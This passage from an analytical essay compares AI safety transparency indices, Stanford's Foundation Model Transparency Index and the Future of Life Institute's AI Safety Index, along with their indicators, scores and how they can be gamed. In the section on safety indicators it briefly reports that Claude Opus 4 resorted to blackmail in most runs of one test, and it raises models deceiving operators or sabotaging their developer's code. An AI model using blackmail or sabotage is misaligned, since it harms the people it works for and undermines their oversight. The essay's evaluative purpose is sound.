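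The index gives elicitation even less attention. One indicator is whether a company releases open-source code and prompts that would let outsiders reproduce all of its risk tests. Prompts can reveal much about how hard the testers tried, but the released versions "need not be the same as what is used internally". A company could therefore publish a simple version of its tests and leave out the tools its testers used, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

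In another respect, the rule requires too much. Anthropic told the team that it keeps some tests private because publishing them could be dangerous and could put the questions into training data. Unlike the STREAM standard, the Stanford index gives no credit for showing sensitive details to an independent party instead. Only IBM earned the point.

No indicator is specifically about misbehaviour by the model. A company that includes such misbehaviour in its list of risks has to report some results. Anthropic included it and disclosed that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test. But none of the five risks in the example answer involves misbehaviour by the model, so a company could follow the example closely and earn the point without checking whether its model deceives its operators or sabotages their work.

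### Safeguards and the security of the weights

The indicator on mitigations efficacy is one of the most useful of the 13. To earn the point, a company must disclose the results of risk tests from before and after safety training. In the example answer, attacks related to bioweapons design succeed 62% of the time before the training and 12% after. The 62% figure is close to what a test of a helpful-only model would show. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point.

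A company can score full marks and still leave large gaps in what it discloses. Anthropic gave no before-and-after results for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. The scorers noted the omission for chemical risks but awarded the point because the company had covered most of its safeguards. The indicator also covers only the measures that a company builds in during the later stages of training, so it does not require evidence of how well the company's monitoring would withstand a skilled attacker with several weeks to work. A companion indicator requires the code and prompts needed to reproduce the safeguard tests, and no company met it.

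A company earns the security point if it discloses "specific steps taken to safeguard the model weights or that none are implemented". The example answer mentions encrypted storage and monthly audits of staff access. An auditor reading this answer would still not know how many employees can reach the weights, how often someone has broken the rules, or whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service or only an ordinary criminal.

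Eight companies earned this point. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, let anyone download the weights of the model being scored for free, so those weights don't need protection from theft. The indicator has still drawn out new information. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing about those commitments by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures because of the index. They also argue that a company can answer at this level of detail with little or no loss of security, and point out that Anthropic and Google answered even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

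### Thresholds, incidents and outside checks

The fairly demanding rule for risk thresholds requires a company to explain which harms it scores, broadly how it scores them, and "what triggers an action to block, delay, or otherwise modify" a release. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or produce weapons of mass destruction. Seven companies earned the point. An auditor would still need a company's records to check whether it kept to its threshold when a launch depended on it.

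The oversight indicator is less helpful for learning who can stop a release. It covers whether any internal or external body reviews core issues before deployment. The example answer describes a monthly advisory board whose recommendations on deployment "are not binding". A company can earn the point by describing a body that cannot stop a release, or by stating that it has no review body.

The indicators on incidents cover policies more than events. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the point for security incidents for its policy on receiving and handling reports, although Anthropic said it does not commit to disclosing its own problems. Anthropic got no point for misuse incidents because the scorers found no policy on when it publishes reports of misuse, even though it had published reports on real cases of people misusing Claude. Those cases would be more useful to an evaluator than the policy.

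These two indicators also leave out incidents in which a company's own model sabotages the company's code. Stanford defines a security incident as an external threat to the model, such as a data breach, and a misuse incident as a person using the model to do harm. A whistleblower policy might help reveal such sabotage, and another indicator covers what protection staff have and how the company investigates their reports. It does not cover how many reports staff have made or what they alleged.

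The indicator on pre-deployment evaluation requires the right disclosures about outside checks. A company must name the outsiders who tested the model before release, give the terms of their work, including any control it had over their findings, and disclose any payments. Anthropic named Apollo Research, the American and British government institutes and several others, but did not earn the point because it did not disclose the terms. The published subtotals imply that only IBM and Writer earned it. A company can also earn the point by stating that no outsider tested its model, so these scores do not prove that outsiders tested IBM's and Writer's models more thoroughly.

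The indicator on external risk evaluation is easier to satisfy. The example answer lists two nonprofits, five independent contractors, no government bodies and 20 researchers, but does not describe what any of them did. Five companies earned the point. The indicator on governments covers which public bodies evaluate the model after release and what they test for, but not what access they have or what they find.

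### Total scores and safety points

For seven of the 13 matching indicators, the published results show which companies earned the point. The seven are all the matching model indicators except risk thresholds.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Points on the seven safety indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 6 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 |
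| OpenAI | 35 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

At the top and bottom of the ranking, a company's total score is a rough guide to its score on these seven safety indicators. IBM leads on both, and the companies near the bottom disclosed almost nothing on the seven. In the middle of the ranking, the total can mislead. Writer's total is more than twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI earned twice as many of the safety points. Much of Writer's lead came from items such as computing power, where it earned all nine points and OpenAI earned none.

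Across the 13 matching indicators, IBM earned 12 points and Anthropic 9. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would still learn far more from Anthropic's disclosures, which cover a more capable model and more dangerous abilities. Each indicator is marked yes or no, so the scores don't reflect either difference.

### Models that only employees use

No indicator covers which models a company's staff use before release, what they use them for, or what controls apply. Several indicators have "internal" in their names, but Stanford defines an internal product as one the developer built. Anthropic therefore answered with Claude.ai, its API and Claude Code, all of which it sells to the public.

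The indicator on release stages comes closest to covering how a company uses a model internally before release. Its example answer includes a two-week internal test before customers get access. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the point for naming three stages: internal testing, early access for selected customers and full release. Anthropic gave no dates and did not say whether staff were using the model for real work during the internal stage. Another indicator covers the roadmap for upcoming models, but a company can satisfy it with a release date and a line about new features.

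The team's choice of models widens the gap. The team scores each company on a flagship model it has released, and left out developers that had released no foundation model in 2025. If a company kept its best model for its own engineers, the team would score the weaker one that customers use. A company that built a very powerful model and released nothing would not appear in the index.

### What the more remote indicators contribute

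Some indicators that seem to have little to do with safety can help experts interpret safety tests. Wan and colleagues argue that outsiders need information about training data to put a model's test results in context. One indicator asks about train-test overlap, the share of test questions that also appear in the training data. In the earlier example, Northlake's model answered 22 of 40 biology questions correctly, or 55%. If it had seen eight of those questions in training and got all eight right, it would have answered only 14 of the other 32 correctly, or 44%, and its overall score would overstate its ability.

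No company earned this point. A company could earn it by reporting overlap for its capability tests, which might cover coding and languages, but not for its tests of dangerous abilities.

Disclosing computing power is useful because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, so outsiders who saw a sharp rise could expect a stronger model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for both the final training run and development as a whole. The developers that use the most, according to estimates by the research group Epoch, disclosed the least.

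The environmental indicators could partly fill this gap, because energy and water use both depend on computing power. The index's example answers assume that data centres use 1.8 megalitres of water for every 1,000 megawatt-hours, and that one megawatt-hour powers 3.74 × 10²¹ calculations. At those rates, a company that disclosed only that it had used 20 megalitres of water would have used about 11,000 megawatt-hours and performed roughly 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, compared with the example company's stated figure of 5 × 10²⁵. An outsider would have to guess the conversion rates, which vary with the hardware and the data centre, but could still roughly estimate the scale.

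Anthropic questioned the relevance of several indicators. It told the index's team that it was unclear how a list of the top outside products built on Claude relates to AI safety, which is a reasonable objection if safety is the index's only purpose. It also doubted that the number of customers with early access shows how responsible a company is. This objection is weaker, because that number indicates how widely a model is used before the public can read its system card.

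## How companies earn points and how a scorecard can be gamed

Under Goodhart's law, a score becomes a less reliable measure once companies try to raise it. When nobody is aiming at the score, a company with many points probably shares a lot. A company trying to raise its score will sensibly start with the points that take the least work. Suppose Northlake sets aside 40 working days to improve its Stanford score. Testing whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon, with and without safeguards, would take all 40 days and earn at most two points. Describing policies and contracts takes a day per indicator, so the same 40 days could earn 40 points. Those descriptions would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing new about the danger.

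Two cases from the Stanford index give some evidence of how much this happens in practice: a 2023 dispute over an openly documented research model and IBM's near-perfect 2025 score.

### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

BLOOM-Z is a language model from BigScience, an international research collaboration that released the model's weights, documented its training data and described its methods in an open-access paper. In the first Stanford index, from October 2023, BLOOM-Z scored 53 out of 100, one point behind the leader, Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 scored 48. Yet *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's statement that it would give no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method.

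About a week after the index appeared, four researchers criticized it on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open language models. They pointed out that GPT-4 had earned half the points for methods and basic model properties, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. They argued that a research index should give GPT-4 zero, and that even an index designed for regulators should give it far less than 48.

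They also counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a research model. BLOOM-Z is not a commercial product, so nobody collects figures on how many people it affects or which industries use it, and collecting them secretly would betray its users. It still lost points for not disclosing them. It lost more points because its rules on permitted use are in a licence and not in a company's terms of service. A developer that had received no government inquiries also scored zero on that question if it did not say so. The scorers sometimes missed documents too. They marked the owner of BLOOM-Z's computers as undisclosed, though the model's paper names it.

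EleutherAI's most relevant criticism about gaming was that the index was "mostly pay-to-win". A company could raise its score by hiring staff to write something about each of the 100 items, even if none of it was serious, but small research groups could not afford to do this. EleutherAI added that the index team had shown companies how to reach 82 points by copying one another's practices.

The critics rescored BLOOM-Z themselves, and they had a stake in the result. By their own account, they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, and three of the BLOOM-Z paper's 19 authors were affiliated with EleutherAI. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, put the corrected score at 87. In the current version, EleutherAI gives 85 and admits that the critics had overlooked a point for open weights. Their factual corrections are easy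 to check, but the score is not independent.

The index team told critics that a developer could earn the points on user data by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI replied that researchers shouldn't have to deny in advance everything someone might suspect. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that BigScience built BLOOM-Z, but explain that they chose the model to assess Hugging Face, which hosts it, because they could track a company over time. All ten developers could contest their scores before publication, and eight did.

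The figure of 82 is weaker evidence of gaming than it sounds. It is the number of indicators that at least one of the ten developers satisfied, and the index team did advise companies to learn from their competitors. But a company that copies a competitor's disclosure practice still has to disclose its own information. To follow Meta in disclosing a model's size, OpenAI would have had to publish the size of GPT-4. Gaming is a stronger concern for policies, because a company can adapt a competitor's policy in an afternoon without changing what it does.

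The next edition is also evidence against the claim that large companies would score highest by hiring writers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gave the top score, 85, to StarCoder, an open code-writing model from another research collaboration. Two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, came next, and Amazon was second from the bottom.

Accepting one of the critics' arguments would make the index less useful for judging catastrophic risk. They didn't think that describing a model's possible harms counted as transparency, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a fair objection to indicators that reward a list of risks, but a poor one to indicators that reward test results. A gun maker that published how often its safety catch failed would be giving customers information they needed.

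Later editions dealt with several of the complaints. From 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, partly because researchers searching the web might miss documents. Under the 2025 rules, a company can also earn points on many indicators by saying that it has nothing to report, or by explaining why it lacks the information. EleutherAI had complained that developers who rent computers often can't find out how much energy they used. The new rules are fairer to those developers, but they also let a company earn points while disclosing little.

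### How IBM reached 95

IBM scored 64 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. That year the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator for the first time. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* prints each answer with the rule, the example and the scorers' reason, so anyone can compare them.

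Some of IBM's wording is nearly identical to the example answers. In the example on payments for licensed data, a company says it can't disclose "compensation for our relationships with B and C" because of its contracts. IBM replaced B and C with a single supplier, Webhose, and left "relationships" in the plural. Following a template isn't wrong in itself, since standard answers are easier to compare and the supplier is real. But a company that follows the template closely has little reason to give more detail than the example does, and on safety IBM often gave less.

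| Indicator | Example answer | IBM's answer | What a risk assessor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks evaluation | Attack success rates for five risks, including hacking and bioweapons design | Scores in seven categories of AttaQ, a test that IBM created | How well an earlier Granite model avoided harmful text |
| Risk thresholds | IBM's counterpart would delay a model that could create bioweapons on its own | IBM would hold back a model that averaged below 0.8 on AttaQ | IBM has a numerical limit, but not one for weapons or hacking ability |
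| Mitigations efficacy | Attack success rates before and after safety training | No results, because IBM did not test the model before safety training | Nothing about how much the training helped |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | METR tests the model and controls publication | Two paid security firms test some Granite models; IBM can keep leaderboard results private | Who checked and who paid, but not what they found |
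| Coordination with government | Either none, or tests with the UK institute | None | IBM arranges no government testing after release |

IBM's limit on AttaQ applies to an average, so a model can meet it despite a bad result in one category. The seven published scores average 0.85. If the score for harmful information fell from 0.86 to 0.52 and the other six stayed the same, the average would still reach 0.8 and IBM could release the model.

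IBM's point for mitigations efficacy is hard to justify. A company can earn it by reporting before-and-after results or by reporting that it "does not mitigate risk in this way", but IBM did neither. Elsewhere in the report, it says it addresses safety risks through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. IBM explained that the usual tests don't suit the model before this training because it can't yet follow instructions, and the scorers accepted the explanation. Wan and colleagues then count IBM among the companies that disclose how well their safeguards work. IBM earned two of its 12 points on the 13 safety indicators in the previous section, this one and the one for government coordination, by reporting that it had not done something.

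The AttaQ scores come from Granite 3.0, but the index assessed Granite 3.3. According to IBM's change log, version 3.2 added step-by-step reasoning and version 3.3 improved the model's mathematical reasoning. A risk assessor would want to know whether the newer model still refuses harmful requests when it reasons first, and the 3.0 results can't show that.

IBM's answers on computing power are much better. It reports that Granite 3.0, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and that the final training run took 5.66 × 10²³ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token, which gives 5.8 × 10²³, close to IBM's figure. The imaginary model in the example answer took nearly 90 times as many. IBM also reports a score of about 8% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. These facts suggest that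 Granite is well behind the frontier, which is probably more reassuring to a risk assessor than the safety scores are.

Other figures in the report don't fit together. IBM says it trained the model on 768 processors over 120 days. That would be 2.2 million processor-hours, but IBM reports 832,102, which 768 processors could complete in about 45 days. Perhaps the processors were idle or doing other work for much of the time. IBM's list of capability tests also includes an AttaQ score of 8.15, which is presumably a mistake because it matches neither the scale nor the values of its other AttaQ scores. The scorers awarded the points without commenting on either discrepancy, though an auditor would have asked about both. Neither discrepancy makes Granite more dangerous.

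Fifteen of IBM's 95 points went to answers that report an absence:

- Eight points are for things IBM says it does not do or that do not apply, such as training on customers' data or building on another model. These answers can be informative.
- Six are for information that IBM says it lacks or cannot share. IBM gave the same answer, that it has no access to usage data, to three different questions and earned three points.
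- One is the point for mitigations efficacy.

The scorers did not accept every answer of this kind. When IBM said that it had no usage data on its largest business customers, they gave it zero, because IBM could have ranked those customers by revenue. IBM would still lead without the 15 points, with 80 to Writer's 72, and Writer might also lose points if its score were adjusted in the same way.

IBM Research's publicity piece *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* cites IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company. In the headline, a score for disclosure becomes a claim about responsibility. Nothing in the report suggests that this was transparency-washing, and IBM did publish far more than its competitors. But the maker of a much more dangerous model could earn many of the same points with similar answers and make the same claim.

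### What a company's effort is worth

In 2025, reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the Stanford team compiled. The gap was widest for the indicators on what goes into a model, which cover data, labour, computing power and cost. On 59% of these indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model itself and 22% of those on its use. This pattern makes sense if the gap is mainly due to companies' private information, such as their organisation charts or data budgets.

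Companies gained more points after the first round of scoring. The team sent each company its provisional marks and gave it a week to make an initial response. Many companies then exchanged emails or held video meetings with the scorers. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each. Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by an average of 9.7 points in this phase, though a few of the changes came from applying the rules more consistently. The average final score was just under 41, so nearly a quarter of it came from this phase. AI21 Labs rose from 47, about the same as Anthropic's final score, to 66.

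Even companies that wrote no report could benefit from replying. Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to the marks the team had given them and finished with 46 and 32 points. The other four companies whose reports the team compiled averaged 18. More open companies may also be more willing to reply, so the difference doesn't measure the value of replying. Still, a low score can reflect a company's refusal to spend time on the index as well as its secrecy. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

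### Four reasons a score can rise

A company's score may rise because it released new information, presented old information more clearly, or learned which empty answers earn points. The average score may also rise because reluctant companies dropped out. Only new information can directly help a risk assessor, although clearer presentation can save time.

The index team's best evidence of new disclosure comes from 2024, when Bommasani and colleagues found that companies had released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024 gained 19 points on average, so new information probably explains most of the rise. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for the same model, Jurassic-2, and roughly half of its 2024 points came from new disclosures.

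Not all of the new information was relevant to safety. Wan and colleagues say that it mainly concerned data workers, computing power and usage policies. Several companies only clarified that they had not used any data workers. The figures on computing power were useful, but there was very little progress in 2024 on evaluating safeguards, and a risk assessor needs those evaluations much more than a usage policy.

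Gains from better presentation are harder to measure. If BigScience had copied the name of its computer's owner from its paper into a form, BLOOM-Z would have gained a point without disclosing anything new. The 2024 reports labelled new disclosures, which helps. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) records that the size of Granite's training data, 2.5 trillion tokens, was already public. IBM's 2025 report has no such labels, so a reader can't easily tell how much of IBM's 31-point rise came from new disclosures.

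Selection had only a small effect on the 2024 average. Cohere and Inflection, which had scored 34 and 21 in 2023, declined to take part. Leaving them out raises the 2023 average from 37 to 39, so their absence accounts for about two points of the 21-point rise. Selection mattered much more in 2025. If the team had scored only the seven companies that wrote reports, as it did in 2024, the average would have fallen by four points instead of 17.

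Empty answers seem to be a smaller problem for the index as a whole than for IBM's safety points. The stricter 2025 rules make it harder to earn points with them. For example, a company must now release code and prompts before it can claim that outsiders can reproduce its tests. The scorers also gave no points for many polite refusals. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged on 33 that it did not disclose the information publicly.

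The overall results are a better defence against the charge of gaming. If gaming were easy and companies cared enough to do it, scores should have gone up, but seven of the nine companies assessed in both 2024 and 2025 scored lower. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM has more to gain from a high rank because it sells to businesses that want assurances about their suppliers. Among the companies with the most dangerous models, indifference to the index is currently a bigger problem than gaming.

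### The Doing Business precedent

Indifference to the score might not last if investors or governments attached money to it. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows what can happen then. From 2003 the bank compared countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, using measures such as how many days it took to register one. Governments advertised their ranks, and some, including India's, set targets for improving them.

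The bank ended the ranking in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership, while the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. China appeared in 78th place instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing.

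Doing Business could also mislead without any misconduct, because it measured mainly what the law required. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures with surveys of firms and found that the legally required time for a procedure was a poor guide to how long firms waited. A government could therefore improve its rank by rewriting a regulation that officials rarely followed. The Stanford index has the same weakness where it awards points for policies. IBM earned its point for misuse reporting with a policy under which executives decide which incidents are serious and disclosure "may be made".

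The data tampering is a less exact parallel. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a Stanford score improperly, and the team publishes its reasons for each mark. But the team negotiates with the companies it ranks, and its host institutions have partnerships with two of them, Google and IBM. In 2023 EleutherAI asked the team to publish every score that changed after a company objected, along with the company's argument and the name of the person who approved the change. The team now reports the average and largest changes. The full list would let outsiders check whether a company had gained its points by supplying facts or by arguing well.

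## The AI Safety Index and its panel of graders

The Stanford scorers check whether a company has disclosed something, while the graders of the AI Safety Index also judge the quality of what it disclosed. The Future of Life Institute published the index's fourth edition in July 2026, and the institute's home page listed no newer one in early December.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover serious safety incidents and military use. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), most of the evidence was public, and a survey of the companies supplemented it.

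Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only the domains in their field, giving every company one letter grade per domain and using their own judgement about which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

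The experts graded against fixed standards, so all nine companies could have failed. In risk assessment, for example, a B means "robust assessments" with good elicitation and limited external review, and an F means "no credible assessment".

### Results of the Summer 2026 edition

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
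|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
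| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point and a minus subtracts the same. Scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade, which would explain why xAI gets an F with 0.65 when a D- is worth 0.7.

Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute's web page and full report both say that no company exceeds a C- in this domain. But every grade table in the report puts the best grade at D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, so D+ is the figure to use. The report also calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one passage, though its tables correctly give a C.

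Small differences in these scores mean very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI dropped a letter grade when its score fell by 0.03 from 2.31 in the previous edition. Between editions, the institute had also added two indicators and a panelist. Larger changes are more informative. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta was the only company to improve.

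The overall score also covers much more than catastrophic risk. The current harms domain includes watermarks, user privacy and lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

### Which indicators judge disclosure and which judge conduct

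Risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing are the three domains most directly related to safety disclosures. Their 20 indicators fall roughly into three kinds, though the institute does not sort them this way and several could fit more than one.

| Domain | What a company discloses | What a company does | What a company promises or says it believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Elicitation methods | Dangerous-capability evaluations; human uplift trials; independent review of evaluations; outside testing before release; bug bounties | |
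| Safety frameworks | | | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance |
| Information sharing | System prompts; behaviour specifications; reports to the G7; answers to the institute's survey | Reporting incidents to governments; lobbying on AI safety laws | The EU Code of Practice; the 2024 Seoul commitments; a 2025 statement on superintelligence; leaders' warnings about extreme risks |

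The information sharing domain has little to do with the eight things outsiders need to know. Only its indicator on incident reports clearly matches one of them. A company can do well in this domain by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions its chatbot follows) and a specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both. These documents help users understand a chatbot, but they don't show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

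The risk assessment domain covers far more of what outsiders need. One indicator concerns human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. No company ran one on the model the panel graded. Anthropic had run two on Claude Opus 4.6 but none on its successor, Opus 4.7. Another concerns whether independent experts have checked a company's own evaluations, and the evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

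Even the conduct indicators in this domain depend on disclosure, because the evidence comes mainly from the companies' model reports. The institute limits the indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations to released models because companies disclose too little about internal ones. As a result, the panel graded Anthropic on Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic's system card describes that model as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which a small group of partners was already using.

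### What a grade can reflect that a yes-or-no mark can't

A panel can distinguish a good threshold for severe or catastrophic harm from a poor one. These thresholds differ widely across the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, and one of Anthropic's two frameworks uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. A yes-or-no indicator could give all three companies the same point.

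A precise threshold can be useless if it doesn't commit the company to any action. xAI sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but does not tie them to specific safeguards or name anyone who must act when a model exceeds them. A reviewer called these thresholds "effectively non-binding", and the company got a D for its framework. Meta sets benchmark thresholds for hacking but none for chemical and biological weapons.

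The panel can also consider who has the authority to stop a release:

- OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results.
- The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.
- Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, according to a reviewer.
- Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, when comparisons with competitors' models play a major role in a decision to proceed.

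Stanford's oversight indicator, which a company can satisfy by describing a purely advisory board, would not separate these arrangements.

Elicitation is another example. OpenAI reports giving its model up to 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, with a computer and hacking tools already installed. Anthropic and Meta describe similar methods. The evidence sheet for xAI records only that the company tested versions of its models without safeguards. An expert can see that xAI's testers may have missed abilities that the other companies' testers would have found.

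Finally, graders can notice when a company weakens a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between editions. This may be because the reviewers judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the reviewers marked Anthropic down for the retreat.

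### SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks

The four indicators in the safety frameworks domain come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of companies' frameworks and last updated them in July 2026. Its criteria follow the usual steps of risk management:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
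- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it defines how much risk is acceptable and turns that into measurable limits.
- Risk treatment: whether it controls access to its models, prevents misuse, offers positive evidence of safety and keeps monitoring.
- Risk governance: whether particular people are responsible for each risk, with independent oversight and public reporting.

The second criterion, the most demanding, requires pairs of indicators, one for the danger and one for the defence. For example, Northlake might commit that if its model scores above 60% on a biology test, its safeguards must block 99% of attempts to get weapon instructions. An auditor could check both numbers. OpenAI's framework has the right structure, with required safeguards for each level of capability, but it describes most of the levels in words rather than numbers.

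SaferAI rates only what companies have published. The institute's panel can also reward other evidence. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- even though neither has a framework, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the institute, so the two ratings do not independently confirm each other if they agree.

### What the company survey added

The institute emailed the companies 35 questions in April 2026. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, and only three about internal deployment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

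Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous edition, credited that year's survey with "providing critical new information to the public". The 2026 answers on outside testing do contain details that an auditor would want:

- OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access.
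- OpenAI provided versions of the model without safety training. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters, but the model itself could presumably still refuse dangerous requests.
- Both companies pay testers, though OpenAI says some decline the money. Both say that payment never depends on the findings.
- Both have the final say over what their own reports include about the results.

OpenAI also disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before any outside tester had finished checking it, which is one of the most valuable facts in the index. The institute writes that OpenAI is the only company to disclose this timing, but the institute's own evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

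Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing. The answer is unflattering, but without it the graders would have had to guess.

### Objections to the method

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the panel disagreed. A company averages 2.0 whether three experts all give it a C or give it an A, a C and an F, but the mixed grades would suggest that the evidence was ambiguous or that the experts were applying different standards. The Stanford team, by contrast, reports how often its two scorers agreed.

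Confidentiality lets academics give a company an F without worrying about their next research partnership. The institute also publishes the evidence the experts saw and many of their comments, so anyone can regrade the companies. But it should also publish the range of grades without names, which would protect the experts equally well.

The index's reliance on companies' own statements is harder to fix. The institute replies that it also uses journalism, outside benchmarks and lawsuits, which sometimes changed reviewers' assessments. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that bars a former employee from criticising it. This defence works for governance and current harms, but it is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because journalists rarely repeat biological weapons evaluations and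 most outside test results reach the public through the companies' reports.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy in the United States and the European Union, and some of its indicators reflect its politics. The indicators cover companies' lobbying over safety laws and whether they endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A company that considers California's SB 53 a badly written law might reasonably object to losing marks for opposing it. Some panelists are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation.

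The best reply is that volunteer experts assign the grades, not the institute's staff. The political indicators also have a limited effect on the ranking. Both are in the information sharing domain, and the top four companies would stay in the same order without it. But the institute still chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence. A panel that thought loss of control unlikely might have graded existential safety more leniently.

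The last objection matters most for anyone using the index to judge disclosure, because a company can get an F either for failing to act or for not disclosing whether it did. In risk assessment, Z.ai and DeepSeek both got Fs, although Z.ai had said that it commissioned no outside tests and DeepSeek had not mentioned any. In governance, Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no reported cases, got Fs. The reviewers disagreed about whether having no reported incidents should count in a company's favour.

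A defender of the index would answer that outsiders can't rely on precautions they can't see, and that a company with good hidden practices can raise its grade by answering a survey. Chinese companies deal with regulators more than with the public, but there is little reason to assume that they give regulators the evaluations they don't publish, since the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks.

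This justifies giving both kinds of company a low grade, but not the same grade. A policymaker could respond to DeepSeek's silence by requiring a report. Z.ai has already reported that it commissioned no outside tests, so a policymaker would need to require the tests themselves. The institute could show this difference by marking each F as "no evidence" or "evidence of poor practice". Its evidence sheets already contain enough detail to do so.

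## How weighting decides the ranking

Both indices combine dozens of judgements into one number for each company, so somebody has to decide how much each judgement counts. For an index with *n* indicators, the total is

*S* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

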